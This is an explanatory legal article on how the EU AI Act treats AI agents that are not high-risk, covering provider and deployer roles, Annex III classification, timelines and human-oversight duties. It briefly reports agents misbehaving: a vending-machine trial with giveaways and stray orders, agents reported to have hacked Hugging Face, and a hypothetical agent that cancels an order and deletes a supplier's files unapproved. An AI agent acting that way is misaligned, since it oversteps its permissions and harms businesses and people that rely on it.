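# AI agents outside the EU AI Act's high-risk categories: who must oversee them

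## AI agents and the parties the EU AI Act regulates

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages until August 2028. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through several steps, using tools that change things outside it, without a human approving every step. The Act requires human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk. Only companies that provide the most capable models have duties concerning loss of control, which is the risk that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. An agent that buys supplies or writes code can run on one of those models without being high-risk itself. In that case, neither rule requires the company using the agent to monitor what it does.

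### How an agent works

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and generates text in reply. With a simple chatbot, someone types a question, the model generates an answer, and the person decides what to do with it.

An agent has more software around the model. Its instructions set out the goal and the limits. Its tools are functions the software can run, such as sending an email or changing a database entry. Its memory is text stored from earlier steps, which the software feeds back to the model when needed. Its permissions are the accounts and access rights that determine which files and systems the tools can reach.

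An agent runs in a loop. The software sends the model the goal, a description of the tools and a record of the steps so far. The model generates either ordinary text or a request to use a tool, in a format the software can execute. The software runs the tool and adds the result to the record, which the model uses to generate the next step. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is complete or a limit is reached. Since the model acts only through the tools, the damage an agent can do depends on its permissions as much as on the quality of the model.

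*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists five distinguishing features of agents. They break a goal into sub-tasks, call external tools, carry out intermediate steps without approval for each one, change things in other systems, and adjust the plan based on the results. The paper treats tool use as the critical difference between an agent and a language model on its own. The approval required varies from a person's confirmation before every action to none at all. In the paper's survey of business uses, a customer-service agent looks up an order and issues a refund, a finance agent reads an invoice, checks it against the purchase order and triggers the payment, and a coding agent writes a program, tests it and puts it on a trial server. The great majority of agents share the same basic design, so an agent's design reveals little about what it could harm.

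Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, draw a similar line between tools that answer single requests and systems that act over long sequences with limited or intermittent oversight. They open with an example from 2025, when Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of a small office vending machine, to stock it, set prices and make a profit. Claude found products that employees wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and the machine had lost money by the end of the month. A later version did better in Anthropic's own offices, but at the Wall Street Journal it lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. A few trials cannot show how often agents fail, and models have improved since. The trials do show that an agent, unlike a chatbot, can act on a mistake before anyone notices it, as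 happened with the fish order.

In a hypothetical case with higher stakes, a model company supplies a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. A software firm builds a purchasing agent on that model and sells it under its own name. A wholesaler buys the agent and lets it email suppliers, place orders and edit records. One night the agent cancels a valid order worth 40,000 euros and deletes a supplier's shared files. Nobody at the wholesaler approved either action. A chatbot running on the same model could have recommended the cancellation, but an employee would have had to carry it out.

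### Why an agent counts as an AI system

The Act has no legal category for agents. Nannini and colleagues regard this as deliberate, because lawmakers defined AI systems by function so that the definition would not need revising whenever the technology took a new form. The nearest thing to an official position on agents is the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer on its help site for people applying the Act.

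In its answer, the European Commission presents it as common ground that an agent receives input from its environment, processes it and takes actions that may affect that environment. Such an agent will typically contain at least one general-purpose AI model and will usually have some form of interface. Recital 97 of the Act (recitals are the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) treats an interface as a component of a system, so a model with an interface is more than a model. The Commission concludes that the existing definitions of "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model" are enough to cover agents, and that the rules attached to both apply.

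That argument depends partly on the words "typically" and "usually", and the Commission explains that it cannot be more precise because people use "agent" for different kinds of things. An agent that starts on a timer and works through the night may have very little interface. The Act's definition of an AI system leads to the same result more directly. Under that definition, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 3*, an AI system is a machine-based system, designed to operate with some degree of autonomy, that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that can influence a physical or virtual environment. It may adapt after deployment but does not have to. Nannini and colleagues find that agents satisfy every element. The purchasing agent plainly does, because it works from emails and records to generate a decision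 to cancel an order, and the cancellation changes the order's status.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act without adding a category for agents. It revised the definition of a safety component and added definitions of small and mid-sized companies, but left those of AI system, provider and deployer unchanged. A new annex lists "agentic AI" under code AIH 0401 as an example of an emerging technology. The code helps authorities record which kinds of system an outside certification body is competent to assess, and it creates no duty for anyone who builds or uses an agent.

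The Act applies to agents that fit its existing categories, but it may not suit them. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act rests on tacit assumptions that systems have clear boundaries and fairly stable risks, and that the people involved have clearly separate roles. They think those assumptions become brittle once a system acts and adapts by itself. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary". Its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, has invited bids for technical help that includes evaluating the safety and security of agents.

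### Model provider, agent provider and deployer

The Act assigns duties to people and organisations according to what they do with an AI model or system. A provider develops a model or system, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for it. A company that puts an AI system into service under its own name is also a provider, even if nobody else uses the system.

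The model company in the example is a *model provider*. Its product is a general-purpose AI model, which the Act defines as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into many different systems or applications. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

Some of these models fall into a stricter class because they present *systemic risk*. The Act defines this as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain,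 the line of companies between the model and its final use. According to Nannini and colleagues, a model enters the class if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) or if the Commission designates it. Autonomy and access to tools can be decisive in a designation, according to the Commission's answer on agents. The frontier model in the example belongs in this class because of its capabilities, not because of the lost 40,000-euro order, which is far too small to be a systemic risk in itself.

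The software firm is the *agent provider*, which the Act calls the provider of an AI system. It is also a "downstream provider" because it has integrated a model into its product. A company can be a downstream provider even if it uses its own model. A frontier company that sells an agent built on its own model is the provider of both the model and the system, and has any duties that apply to each.

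The wholesaler is the *deployer*, a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. If its own programmers had built the agent on the frontier model and run it under the wholesaler's name, the wholesaler would have been both provider and deployer. A company can easily take on both roles without noticing, since it needs only a few programmers to connect a rented model to its mail and order book.

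The definition of deployer excludes anyone who uses an AI system in a personal, non-professional activity. A person who uses a shopping agent to buy the family's groceries is therefore not a deployer and has none of a deployer's duties, but a self-employed caterer who uses the same agent to buy supplies for the business is a deployer. The same person can be a deployer for some uses of an agent and not for others, because the definition depends on the activity. The company that supplied the agent is its provider in both cases.

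The supplier whose files disappeared has none of these roles. It did not build the agent or choose to use it, and it may not have known that an agent could open the shared folder.

### Two tracks and their dates

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act sorted AI by level of risk. Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, later added a chapter on general-purpose models. As a result, the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026.

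The Act's rules for AI systems depend mostly on how a system is used. *AI Act*, the European Commission's public overview of the law, describes four levels of risk. The highest covers nine prohibited practices, such as social scoring and harmful manipulation. The second covers high-risk systems, which are classified by the product they belong to or by a use listed in Annex III, such as sorting job applications. Some other systems, including chatbots, have transparency duties, and the rest present minimal or no risk. The requirements for the top two levels differ greatly from those for the lower two, and Gardhouse and colleagues point out that most of the Act's substantive obligations apply only to high-risk systems.

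The Act's rules for general-purpose models depend much less on the eventual use. Every provider of such a model has some duties, and providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk, including the risk of loss of control. An agent built on another company's model therefore involves what Nannini and colleagues call two distinct regulatory objects, and a different company is answerable for each. The purchasing agent's model can be subject to the strictest duties for models while the agent itself is subject to some of the lightest duties for AI systems.

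The tracks also have different timetables. The Act's rules on high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for systems tied to regulated products. The Digital Omnibus postponed both dates, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the required standards, on quality management. Parliament adopted the Omnibus on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original August 2026 date.

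| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency; enforcement of the model duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Ninth prohibition, on generating non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for systems that are high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III |
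| 2 August 2028 | Duties for systems that are high-risk because of the product they belong to |

Human oversight is among the postponed duties, so the Act doesn't require anyone to arrange it until December 2027, even for an agent that ranks job candidates. A high-risk system that is already lawfully on the market when its compliance date arrives is exempt from the new duties until its design changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

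The rules for models are further along. As ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* sets out, the chapter on models took effect on 2 August 2025 without the article on fines, so for a year the Commission could not fine providers for breaching their duties. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market before that day into compliance, according to Gesser, Kelly and Hirst, lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton. Since enforcement began on 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains.

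The first large cases under the AI Act may well concern agents. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission could open investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that month, over agents that had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and three other firms.

National authorities, which supervise most AI systems, would also supervise a purchasing agent like the wholesaler's. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) names them alongside the AI Office as enforcers since August. The Omnibus gives the AI Office exclusive supervision of a system only in certain cases, chiefly where the same company or corporate group developed both the system and its model, with exceptions for some sectors. In the example, the model company answers to the AI Office,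 while the software firm and the wholesaler answer to national authorities. If the model company had built the agent itself, the AI Office would normally supervise it as provider of both the model and the agent, and the wholesaler would still answer to its national authority. Gardhouse and colleagues expect this division of powers to make agents harder to supervise and perhaps to delay intervention when something goes wrong.

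## Which agents count as high-risk and which do not

Under Article 6 of the Act, a system can be classed as high-risk either through a regulated product or through a use listed in Annex III. How much the system can do without a person's approval is not a criterion in either case.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) is the fullest official reading of Article 6. The Commission published it on 19 May in three parts, which cover general principles, products and Annex III. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. National authorities are still likely to start from it, and Secure Privacy, a vendor of compliance software, warns that a provider who departs from it will need to document its reasons. The consultation ran until 23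 July, a month longer than planned. The Commission promised to adopt final guidelines by the end of 2026, but does not appear to have published them by early December. It will probably have to revise some of the part on products, because the draft predates the Digital Omnibus's new definition of a safety component.

### The product route

An AI system is high-risk under Article 6(1) if it meets two conditions. First, it must be a product covered by one of the EU safety laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. Second, the product must need a third-party conformity assessment, a check by an outside body before sale. The Annex I laws cover products that include machinery, toys, lifts, medical devices, cars and aircraft. Nannini and colleagues give the example of a clinical agent that suggests diagnoses from patient data, if its purpose meets the legal definition of a medical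 device. Software can also qualify if it is supplied as an update, an add-on or a remote service, even if it wasn't in the product when the customer bought it.

Under the 2024 definition, a component is a safety component if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce danger, or if its failure would endanger people's health and safety or property. The European Commission illustrates this with software for household gas appliances. A program that makes combustion more efficient has no safety function, but it is still a safety component if a malfunction could cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide. A program that schedules the heating to save energy is not a safety component, because its failure would leave the household with a cold room or a higher bill.

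Purely financial loss does not count as endangerment, and the Commission names billing controls and processing customers' claims as functions with no safety role. The purchasing agent that cancelled a 40,000-euro order is clearly not high-risk by this route, because it is not part of any regulated product and its mistake put nobody in physical danger.

### The eight areas of Annex III

Office agents are more likely to become high-risk under Article 6(2), which refers to Annex III. The annex covers eight areas:

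- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment, the management of workers and access to self-employment
- essential private services and essential public services and benefits
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- the administration of justice and democratic processes

Working in one of these areas does not by itself make an agent high-risk, because each area covers only a short list of uses. The European Commission treats these lists as exhaustive unless it formally amends them. In employment, the listed uses include recruiting and selecting people, deciding on their pay, hours, promotion or dismissal, and monitoring or evaluating their performance. Allocating tasks is listed only when it depends on someone's behaviour or personal traits.

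Under these distinctions, agents that do similar work can be classified differently. An agent that assigns shifts according to which employees are free falls outside Annex III, but one that gives the best shifts to people with good punctuality records and customer ratings falls under it. An agent that suggests flights and hotels to employees is outside, provided they can book something else within company policy. A tool that ranks job seekers for an employer is covered, while one that ranks vacancies for a job seeker is not, because the candidate controls it and the employer never sees the result.

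### Exemptions, profiling and human review

An agent intended for a listed use can still escape the class under Article 6(3), which exempts systems that do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The provider must show that the system is intended to do at least one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as checking an applicant's bar membership against the official register
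- improve the result of work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a manager's completed promotion report
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment, such as by finding the legal provisions that an official will need when deciding a benefits claim

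A system has to meet only one of the conditions to be exempt, and the provider does not have to prove separately that it is harmless. But the European Commission wants the conditions read narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. Sorting school applications by grade level is procedural, but marking documents as "useful" or "less useful" is not, because it involves judgement. A system that recommends an outcome in a particular case also goes beyond preparing for the decision.

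Few agents qualify for the exemption from high-risk status, since people usually want an agent to carry a task through to the end. An agent that only arranges interview times with applicants is exempt, but it is high-risk if it first reads the applications and invites the ten best candidates.

An agent that profiles people cannot be exempt. The Act uses the definition of profiling in the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main data protection law, which covers automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work, economic situation, reliability or behaviour. The Commission gives the example of a tool that looks for inconsistencies in a firm's hiring decisions. The tool could be exempt because it detects patterns, but it remains high-risk if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. An agent that keeps notes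 on people from one task to the next could also remain high-risk, even if every task looked clerical. Profiling does not make an agent high-risk outside the listed uses, such as when a marketing agent profiles customers.

The provider decides for itself whether an exemption applies, and must document its reasoning before it puts the system on the market. A national authority can review that decision, order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules, and fine it for misclassifying a system to avoid them.

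Adding a human reviewer does not take an agent out of the high-risk class. In one of the Commission's examples, a background-check tool labels job applicants as low, medium or high risk. A caseworker formally reviews the files, but applicants with the worst label may drop out before anyone opens theirs. The tool is high-risk despite the formal review. Human involvement matters only as evidence for an exemption. According to the law firm Freshfields's summary of the draft, it may support an argument that the system's own function is limited or preparatory.

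Because having a reviewer does not lower an agent's class, an agent does not become high-risk by running without one. The second point matters more for agents. An agent for an unlisted use stays outside the high-risk categories whether somebody approves each step or nobody looks at it for a week.

### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

Classification under Annex III depends on the system's *intended purpose*, as does much of the product route. The Act defines this as the use the provider intends for the system, including the specific context and conditions of use, as stated in the provider's instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation. The definition does not include an agent's access rights or its record of mistakes.

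The approach comes from product-safety law, which requires manufacturers to assess a product before anyone uses it. An agent's provider must likewise classify it before putting it on the market or into service. At that point, the provider knows what it built the agent for but not what every customer will do with it. A recruitment agent is therefore high-risk before any employer uses it.

The Act has a separate term, *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, for use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. Suppose the software firm sells its purchasing agent only for ordering stock, and a warehouse manager uses it to compare applicants for a driver's job. The firm could have foreseen this misuse, since an agent that can compare offers can also compare CVs, but the misuse does not make the firm's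 product high-risk. Article 9 requires the provider to include foreseeable misuse in its risk assessment only if the system is high-risk for some other reason.

Nannini and colleagues advise agent providers to begin classification by asking what deployers will use the agent for and which uses are reasonably foreseeable. This is sensible for a company that wants to avoid surprises, but it doesn't quite match Article 6, which bases classification on the purpose the provider specifies.

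### Coding, purchasing, invoice and recruitment agents

Nannini and colleagues sort common business agents into nine categories. For each category, they describe what the agent does, which outside systems it needs and which laws its actions trigger. They find that an agent's legal position depends on the field it works in, the actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect.

A *coding agent* is not normally high-risk. Nannini and colleagues list transparency rules and the EU's product-security law among those that could apply to it, but nothing in Annex III. They also note that a draft European cybersecurity standard identifies open-ended code execution as a risk. But that standard is meant to support the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which an ordinary coding agent does not have to meet. The agent would become high-risk if the provider sold it as a way for employers to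 evaluate their programmers, a use listed in Annex III. A function that points out errors only to the programmer who made them would not make it high-risk.

The *purchasing agent* has no category of its own in the taxonomy, and buying supplies is not a listed use. It can come close to one, though, because Annex III covers the selection of self-employed people as well as employees, and some of the wholesaler's suppliers may be sole traders, such as a van driver or a freelance designer. In a footnote, the European Commission explains that a system for evaluating tenders is not high-risk merely because a sole trader could submit one, as long as the system evaluates the offer and does not in effect select or exclude the person.

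An agent that only compares prices and delivery dates is not high-risk. If its provider adds a feature that chooses between self-employed drivers based on how quickly they reply and how past customers rated them, the agent is probably high-risk. The Commission considers a similar system high-risk, one that ranks outside lawyers by response time and performance ratings. The agent's ability to cancel an order worth 40,000 euros does not affect its classification.

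An ordinary invoice agent is also outside the high-risk category, even if it pays out large sums every night. According to Nannini and colleagues, a finance agent becomes high-risk if it assesses creditworthiness. Annex III covers this only for natural persons, so an agent that reads a company's balance sheet before granting it credit does not qualify. An agent that looks for forged invoices does not qualify either, because detecting financial fraud is exempt.

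A recruitment agent that screens CVs and ranks candidates is clearly high-risk. The Commission's example is a matching tool that gives recruiters a list such as the top five candidates. It is high-risk even though recruiters can override it, because they use its ranking as a primary input. A recruitment agent like this also evaluates people using their personal data, so its provider would find it very hard to deny that it profiles them. A program that writes a job description from tasks and qualifications a recruiter has chosen is exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task, but one that works out the qualifications itself is not.

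### A general assistant asked to rank job applicants

A general assistant can do the recruitment agent's work even if nobody sold it for that purpose. Suppose the wholesaler subscribes to an assistant that handles email, calendars and documents. An office manager gives it forty applications for a warehouse job and asks for the best five. Ranking applicants is a listed use, but it is debatable whether the assistant's maker or the wholesaler is the provider of a high-risk system.

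On one reading, the provider determines whether an agent with many possible uses counts as high-risk. Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's general principles covers systems that their providers present as broadly applicable. If the provider's materials do not consistently limit the system or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, particularly where they are "feasible and reasonably foreseeable given the system's functionalities and capabilities". These materials include contracts, terms of service, usage policies, advertising and instructions.

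A disclaimer alone does not keep an assistant out of the high-risk class. If the terms of service forbid recruitment but the maker's demonstration video shows the assistant shortlisting candidates, the assistant is high-risk. Any limits on use must be clear, concrete and consistent across all the maker's materials. The draft does not require the maker to block forbidden requests technically, so an assistant that can rank applicants could stay outside the class if its maker's documents are consistent enough. Nannini and colleagues go further, advising makers of general-purpose agent platforms either to restrict the intended purpose both contractually and technically, or to design for the strictest class of use they can foresee. A maker that does neither risks taking on a high-risk provider's obligations because of what a customer does, or at least a duty to assist the provider.

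On the other reading, the wholesaler is responsible. Under Article 25(1)(c), a deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk. The wholesaler bought an office assistant and used it to select employees, so it would have a provider's duties as well as a deployer's, although it did not build the assistant and may know little about how it works.

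The two readings are compatible when the maker's position on recruitment is clear. If the maker advertises the assistant for recruitment, the assistant was high-risk from the start and the wholesaler is only its deployer. If the maker credibly excludes recruitment, the assistant was not high-risk, and Article 25 can shift responsibility to the wholesaler. The case is difficult when the maker sells the assistant for "any office task" and neither promotes recruitment nor rules it out.

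In that case the wording of the Act favours the maker, because the definition of intended purpose refers to a specific context and conditions that the provider has specified, and a provider that has never mentioned recruitment has not specified any for it. Inferring a purpose from foreseeable uses also weakens the Act's distinction between intended use and misuse. The Commission has the better practical argument, since a maker could otherwise avoid the high-risk rules by describing its product vaguely while profiting from every use customers find for it. The maker also has the technical documentation and can test the assistant, whereas the wholesaler can do little more than read the manual. A court could reasonably accept either argument, so a maker that wants certainty has good reason to exclude the listed uses explicitly.

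It is also unclear how much a deployer must do to change a system's purpose. The office manager typed one request and left the software as it was. A standing instruction to rank every application sent to the company's inbox would be a stronger case for a change of purpose, because the wholesaler would then be using the assistant regularly for recruitment. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle the point.

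If responsibility does shift, the original maker is no longer the provider of that specific system under the 2024 wording of Article 25(2). It must still cooperate with the new provider by supplying the necessary information, technical access and other assistance. However, it does not have to hand over documentation if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The Digital Omnibus amended the Act in 2026, so the text of Article 25(2) may have changed.

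Under the 2024 wording, a clear exclusion therefore keeps the assistant out of the high-risk class and frees the maker from the duty to help a customer who ignores the exclusion. That customer would have to meet a provider's obligations without the necessary documents.

### Agents that divide a task

A provider might try to avoid the high-risk class by splitting the ranking of applicants into smaller steps. For example, a coordinating agent might receive the forty applications and divide the work among four other agents. One extracts dates and qualifications from the CVs, another checks certificates, a third compares each applicant's experience with the job description, and a fourth books interviews with the highest scorers. Extracting data, checking certificates and booking interviews could each be exempt if they were separate products.

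The European Commission treats several AI systems as one if they have a combined purpose or joint outputs that materially influence a decision about an individual. This explicitly includes agents that coordinate through linked actions, if those actions together serve a high-risk purpose. The coordinating agent and its four helpers therefore count as one high-risk system, and the exemptions for the smaller tasks no longer apply. A component keeps its exemption only if it is separable and its output does not feed into the decision. A calendar program that the whole company uses to reserve meeting rooms would remain outside the high-risk system.

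This rule is easy to apply when one company designs the arrangement and sells it for use in hiring, but harder when the helpers come from different providers and the coordinating agent chooses them while running. Providers classify their products before putting them on the market, and at that stage perhaps nobody has planned this combination.

If the wholesaler itself had connected the agents for recruitment and put the result into service under its own name, it would be the provider of the combined system. If the office manager had only given a general coordinating agent an open instruction to fill the vacancy, responsibility would depend first on how credibly the agent's maker had excluded recruitment, and then on Article 25. The draft does not explain how to classify helper agents whose providers never intended them for hiring and did not know about the vacancy.

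### Agents that remain outside

Agents in most of the taxonomy's nine categories are not high-risk unless they have some further function. The table lists the conditions that Nannini and colleagues identify.

| Agent category | What would make it high-risk |
|---|---|
| Customer service | A role in credit or insurance decisions |
| Recruitment | Its ordinary work of screening and ranking |
| Coding | No condition listed |
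| Finance and accounting | Assessing creditworthiness |
| Sales and marketing | No condition listed |
| Research | Supplying results for high-risk decisions |
| IT operations | Use in critical infrastructure |
| Healthcare | Being a regulated medical device |
| Personal assistant | No condition listed |

The European Commission counts fewer IT operations agents as high-risk than the table suggests. An agent that restarts servers for a cloud company is high-risk only if it meets two conditions. It must be a safety component, which in critical infrastructure means that it directly protects the physical integrity of the facility, and a member state must have identified the company as a critical entity under a separate EU directive. A system that controls the fire alarms in a cloud computing centre meets the first condition. A system that handles fault reports or optimises the network does not,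 and neither does one used only for cybersecurity. An IT agent can therefore have enough access to take down a large online service and still not be high-risk.

The entry for personal assistants may be too lenient if the Commission keeps its draft approach to general-purpose systems. Under that approach, an assistant advertised for every kind of work would be high-risk, even if most customers used it only to answer email and book flights.

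An agent remains outside the high-risk categories if it is built for an unlisted use, if it is a general agent whose maker credibly excludes the listed uses, or if its part in a listed use is limited enough for an exemption. An exempt system can lose its exemption if its provider adds a score or a recommendation, or if someone makes it part of a larger system that influences decisions about individuals. A general agent can become high-risk if its maker advertises it for a listed use. The purchasing agent's status is more secure, because it stays outside as long as its purpose remains the same, however much money and access the wholesaler gives it. Its provider claims no exemption under Article 6(3), so it does not have to document why the agent is not high-risk.

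## The oversight duties that do not apply, and what the Act still requires

Because the purchasing agent is not high-risk, Article 14 of the Act does not require the software firm to design it for human oversight, and Article 26 does not require the wholesaler to assign anyone to supervise it. Both companies still have lighter duties, and national authorities keep limited powers over the agent.

### How Articles 14 and 26 work together

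Article 14 applies to the provider. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those that arise from foreseeable misuse. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

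- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar

The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, context of use and level of autonomy. A high-risk agent that acts more independently needs stronger oversight, although autonomy is not a factor in deciding whether an agent is high-risk.

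The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employee who notices a problem but has no authority to stop the agent would not be enough. The deployer must also monitor the system on the basis of the instructions. If it has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. It must also keep the automatic logs that it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

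Each article depends on the other. Suppose a recruitment agent has a screen that shows the reason for each rejection, and its instructions call for a trained recruiter to check a sample every day. The screen is useless if the employer assigns nobody to look at it. If the software showed only the five winning candidates, even a conscientious recruiter could do little. Deployers must monitor the agent according to its instructions, so vague instructions also reduce what they have to do.

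If the wholesaler becomes a provider by turning a general office assistant into a recruitment tool, it must design the oversight as well as carry it out. The Digital Omnibus rewrote Article 25(2) to specify the help the wholesaler can expect from the assistant's maker: technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. Makers that clearly rule out high-risk use are still exempt, so the wholesaler might have to design safeguards for software whose weaknesses it does not know.

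Gardhouse and colleagues read the Act as leaving a gap even in the ordinary case, because the provider must specify oversight measures but the deployer does not have to implement them. They argue that the general duty to follow instructions does not clearly extend to complex oversight arrangements, and that the monitoring duty requires the deployer only to observe passively and suspend use when a risk arises.

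This reading seems too generous to deployers. Article 26(3) leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". That wording makes little sense if implementation is optional, and Article 26(1) separately requires measures to ensure use according to the instructions. Still, the Act does not directly state that the deployer must implement every measure the provider specifies. The Commission may settle the question in its guidelines on high-risk duties, which the Digital Omnibus requires to cover Article 26.

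### Duties that apply to every agent or to certain outputs

The prohibitions in Article 5 apply to all AI systems and bind both providers and deployers, since they cover selling a system, putting it into service and using it. The European Commission considers the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities particularly relevant to agents. It adds that agent providers may need to build in safeguards against prohibited practices that are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. An agent that pressures confused elderly customers into ruinous contracts could break these rules even if nobody designed it to, because the ban on manipulation covers a system's effects as well as its objectives. A purchasing agent that exaggerates a rival supplier's discount probably would not break them, because the harm is too small.

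The newest prohibition, on generating non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material, matters mainly for general assistants with image tools. A provider breaches it by selling a system intended to make such material, or one that lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards when such output is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result. A deployer breaches it only by using a system to make such material. The prohibition makes providers responsible for foreseeable uses they never intended, which the Act's high-risk classification does not do.

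Article 4, on AI literacy, also binds the providers and deployers of all AI systems. The 2024 version required them to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, to the best of their ability. Since the Digital Omnibus took effect, they must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy of their staff" and of others who operate or use AI systems on their behalf. They must consider what these people already know, their experience, the context in which they will use the systems, and the people affected. Under the new text, they do not have to guarantee any particular level of literacy in any individual. Parliament and the Council explained that a stricter duty did not suit every company and especially burdened small ones.

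The wholesaler therefore has to help its purchasing staff understand the agent, for example with a short course on its limits and typical mistakes. Nobody has to use that knowledge to watch the agent, and the course does not have to cover how to stop it.

The penalty for ignoring Article 4 depends on who supervises the company. The AI Office can fine companies that it alone supervises for breaching any provision of the Act that applies to them. The software firm and the wholesaler would face whatever penalties their member states have set.

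Article 50 sets out the transparency duties. Most of those relevant to agents fall on the provider:

- A provider whose system interacts directly with people must design it so that they know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.
- A provider whose system generates synthetic audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable form, with exceptions for uses such as standard editing. The Digital Omnibus gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply.
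- A deployer must disclose deepfakes, and must disclose AI-generated text that it publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.
- A deployer that uses AI to recognise emotions or to categorise people by biometric data must tell the people concerned.

The purchasing agent writes to suppliers' employees, so the software firm must design it to tell them that they are dealing with AI. The marking rule also covers text and probably applies to these emails. The wholesaler has no duty under Article 50, because an email about an order is neither a deepfake nor published to inform the public. Even fewer duties may apply to an agent that contacts no one. Nannini and colleagues list Article 50 for customer-service, coding and marketing agents in their table of agent types, but not for a finance agent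 that processes invoices.

The transparency notice could have helped with the cancelled order. A sales clerk who knew that an AI system had sent the cancellation might have phoned the wholesaler to check. But that would have depended on the clerk's caution, and the notice would not have helped with the deleted files.

Article 95 requires the AI Office and member states to encourage voluntary codes of conduct under which providers of systems that are not high-risk apply some or all of the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14. The Digital Omnibus kept this arrangement and only added small mid-sized companies to those whose interests the authorities must consider. A software firm could therefore promise to build the purchasing agent to Article 14 standards. That promise would not commit the wholesaler to assigning a supervisor, because such a code does not extend the deployer's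 duties in Article 26. Deployers can join voluntary codes of their own, on matters such as ethics and AI literacy.

### The purchasing agent's duties compared

The table compares the current agent with the version that rates and chooses self-employed drivers, which would probably be high-risk. The extra duties for that version will apply from December 2027.

| Duty | Software firm now | Wholesaler now | Software firm if high-risk | Wholesaler if high-risk |
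|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid prohibited practices (Article 5) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Support staff's AI literacy (Article 4) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inform people about the AI | Yes, those it contacts | No | Yes, those it contacts | Yes, drivers subject to its decisions |
| Mark generated text | Probably | No | Probably | No |
| Design the agent for human oversight | No | No | Yes | No |
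| Assign competent people to oversee it | No | No | No | Yes |
| Monitor it after sale or during use | No | No | Yes, through a monitoring plan | Yes, on the basis of the instructions |
| Act when a risk appears | No specific duty | No specific duty | Correct, withdraw or disable it as needed | Suspend use and inform others |
| Report serious incidents | No | No | Yes | Yes |
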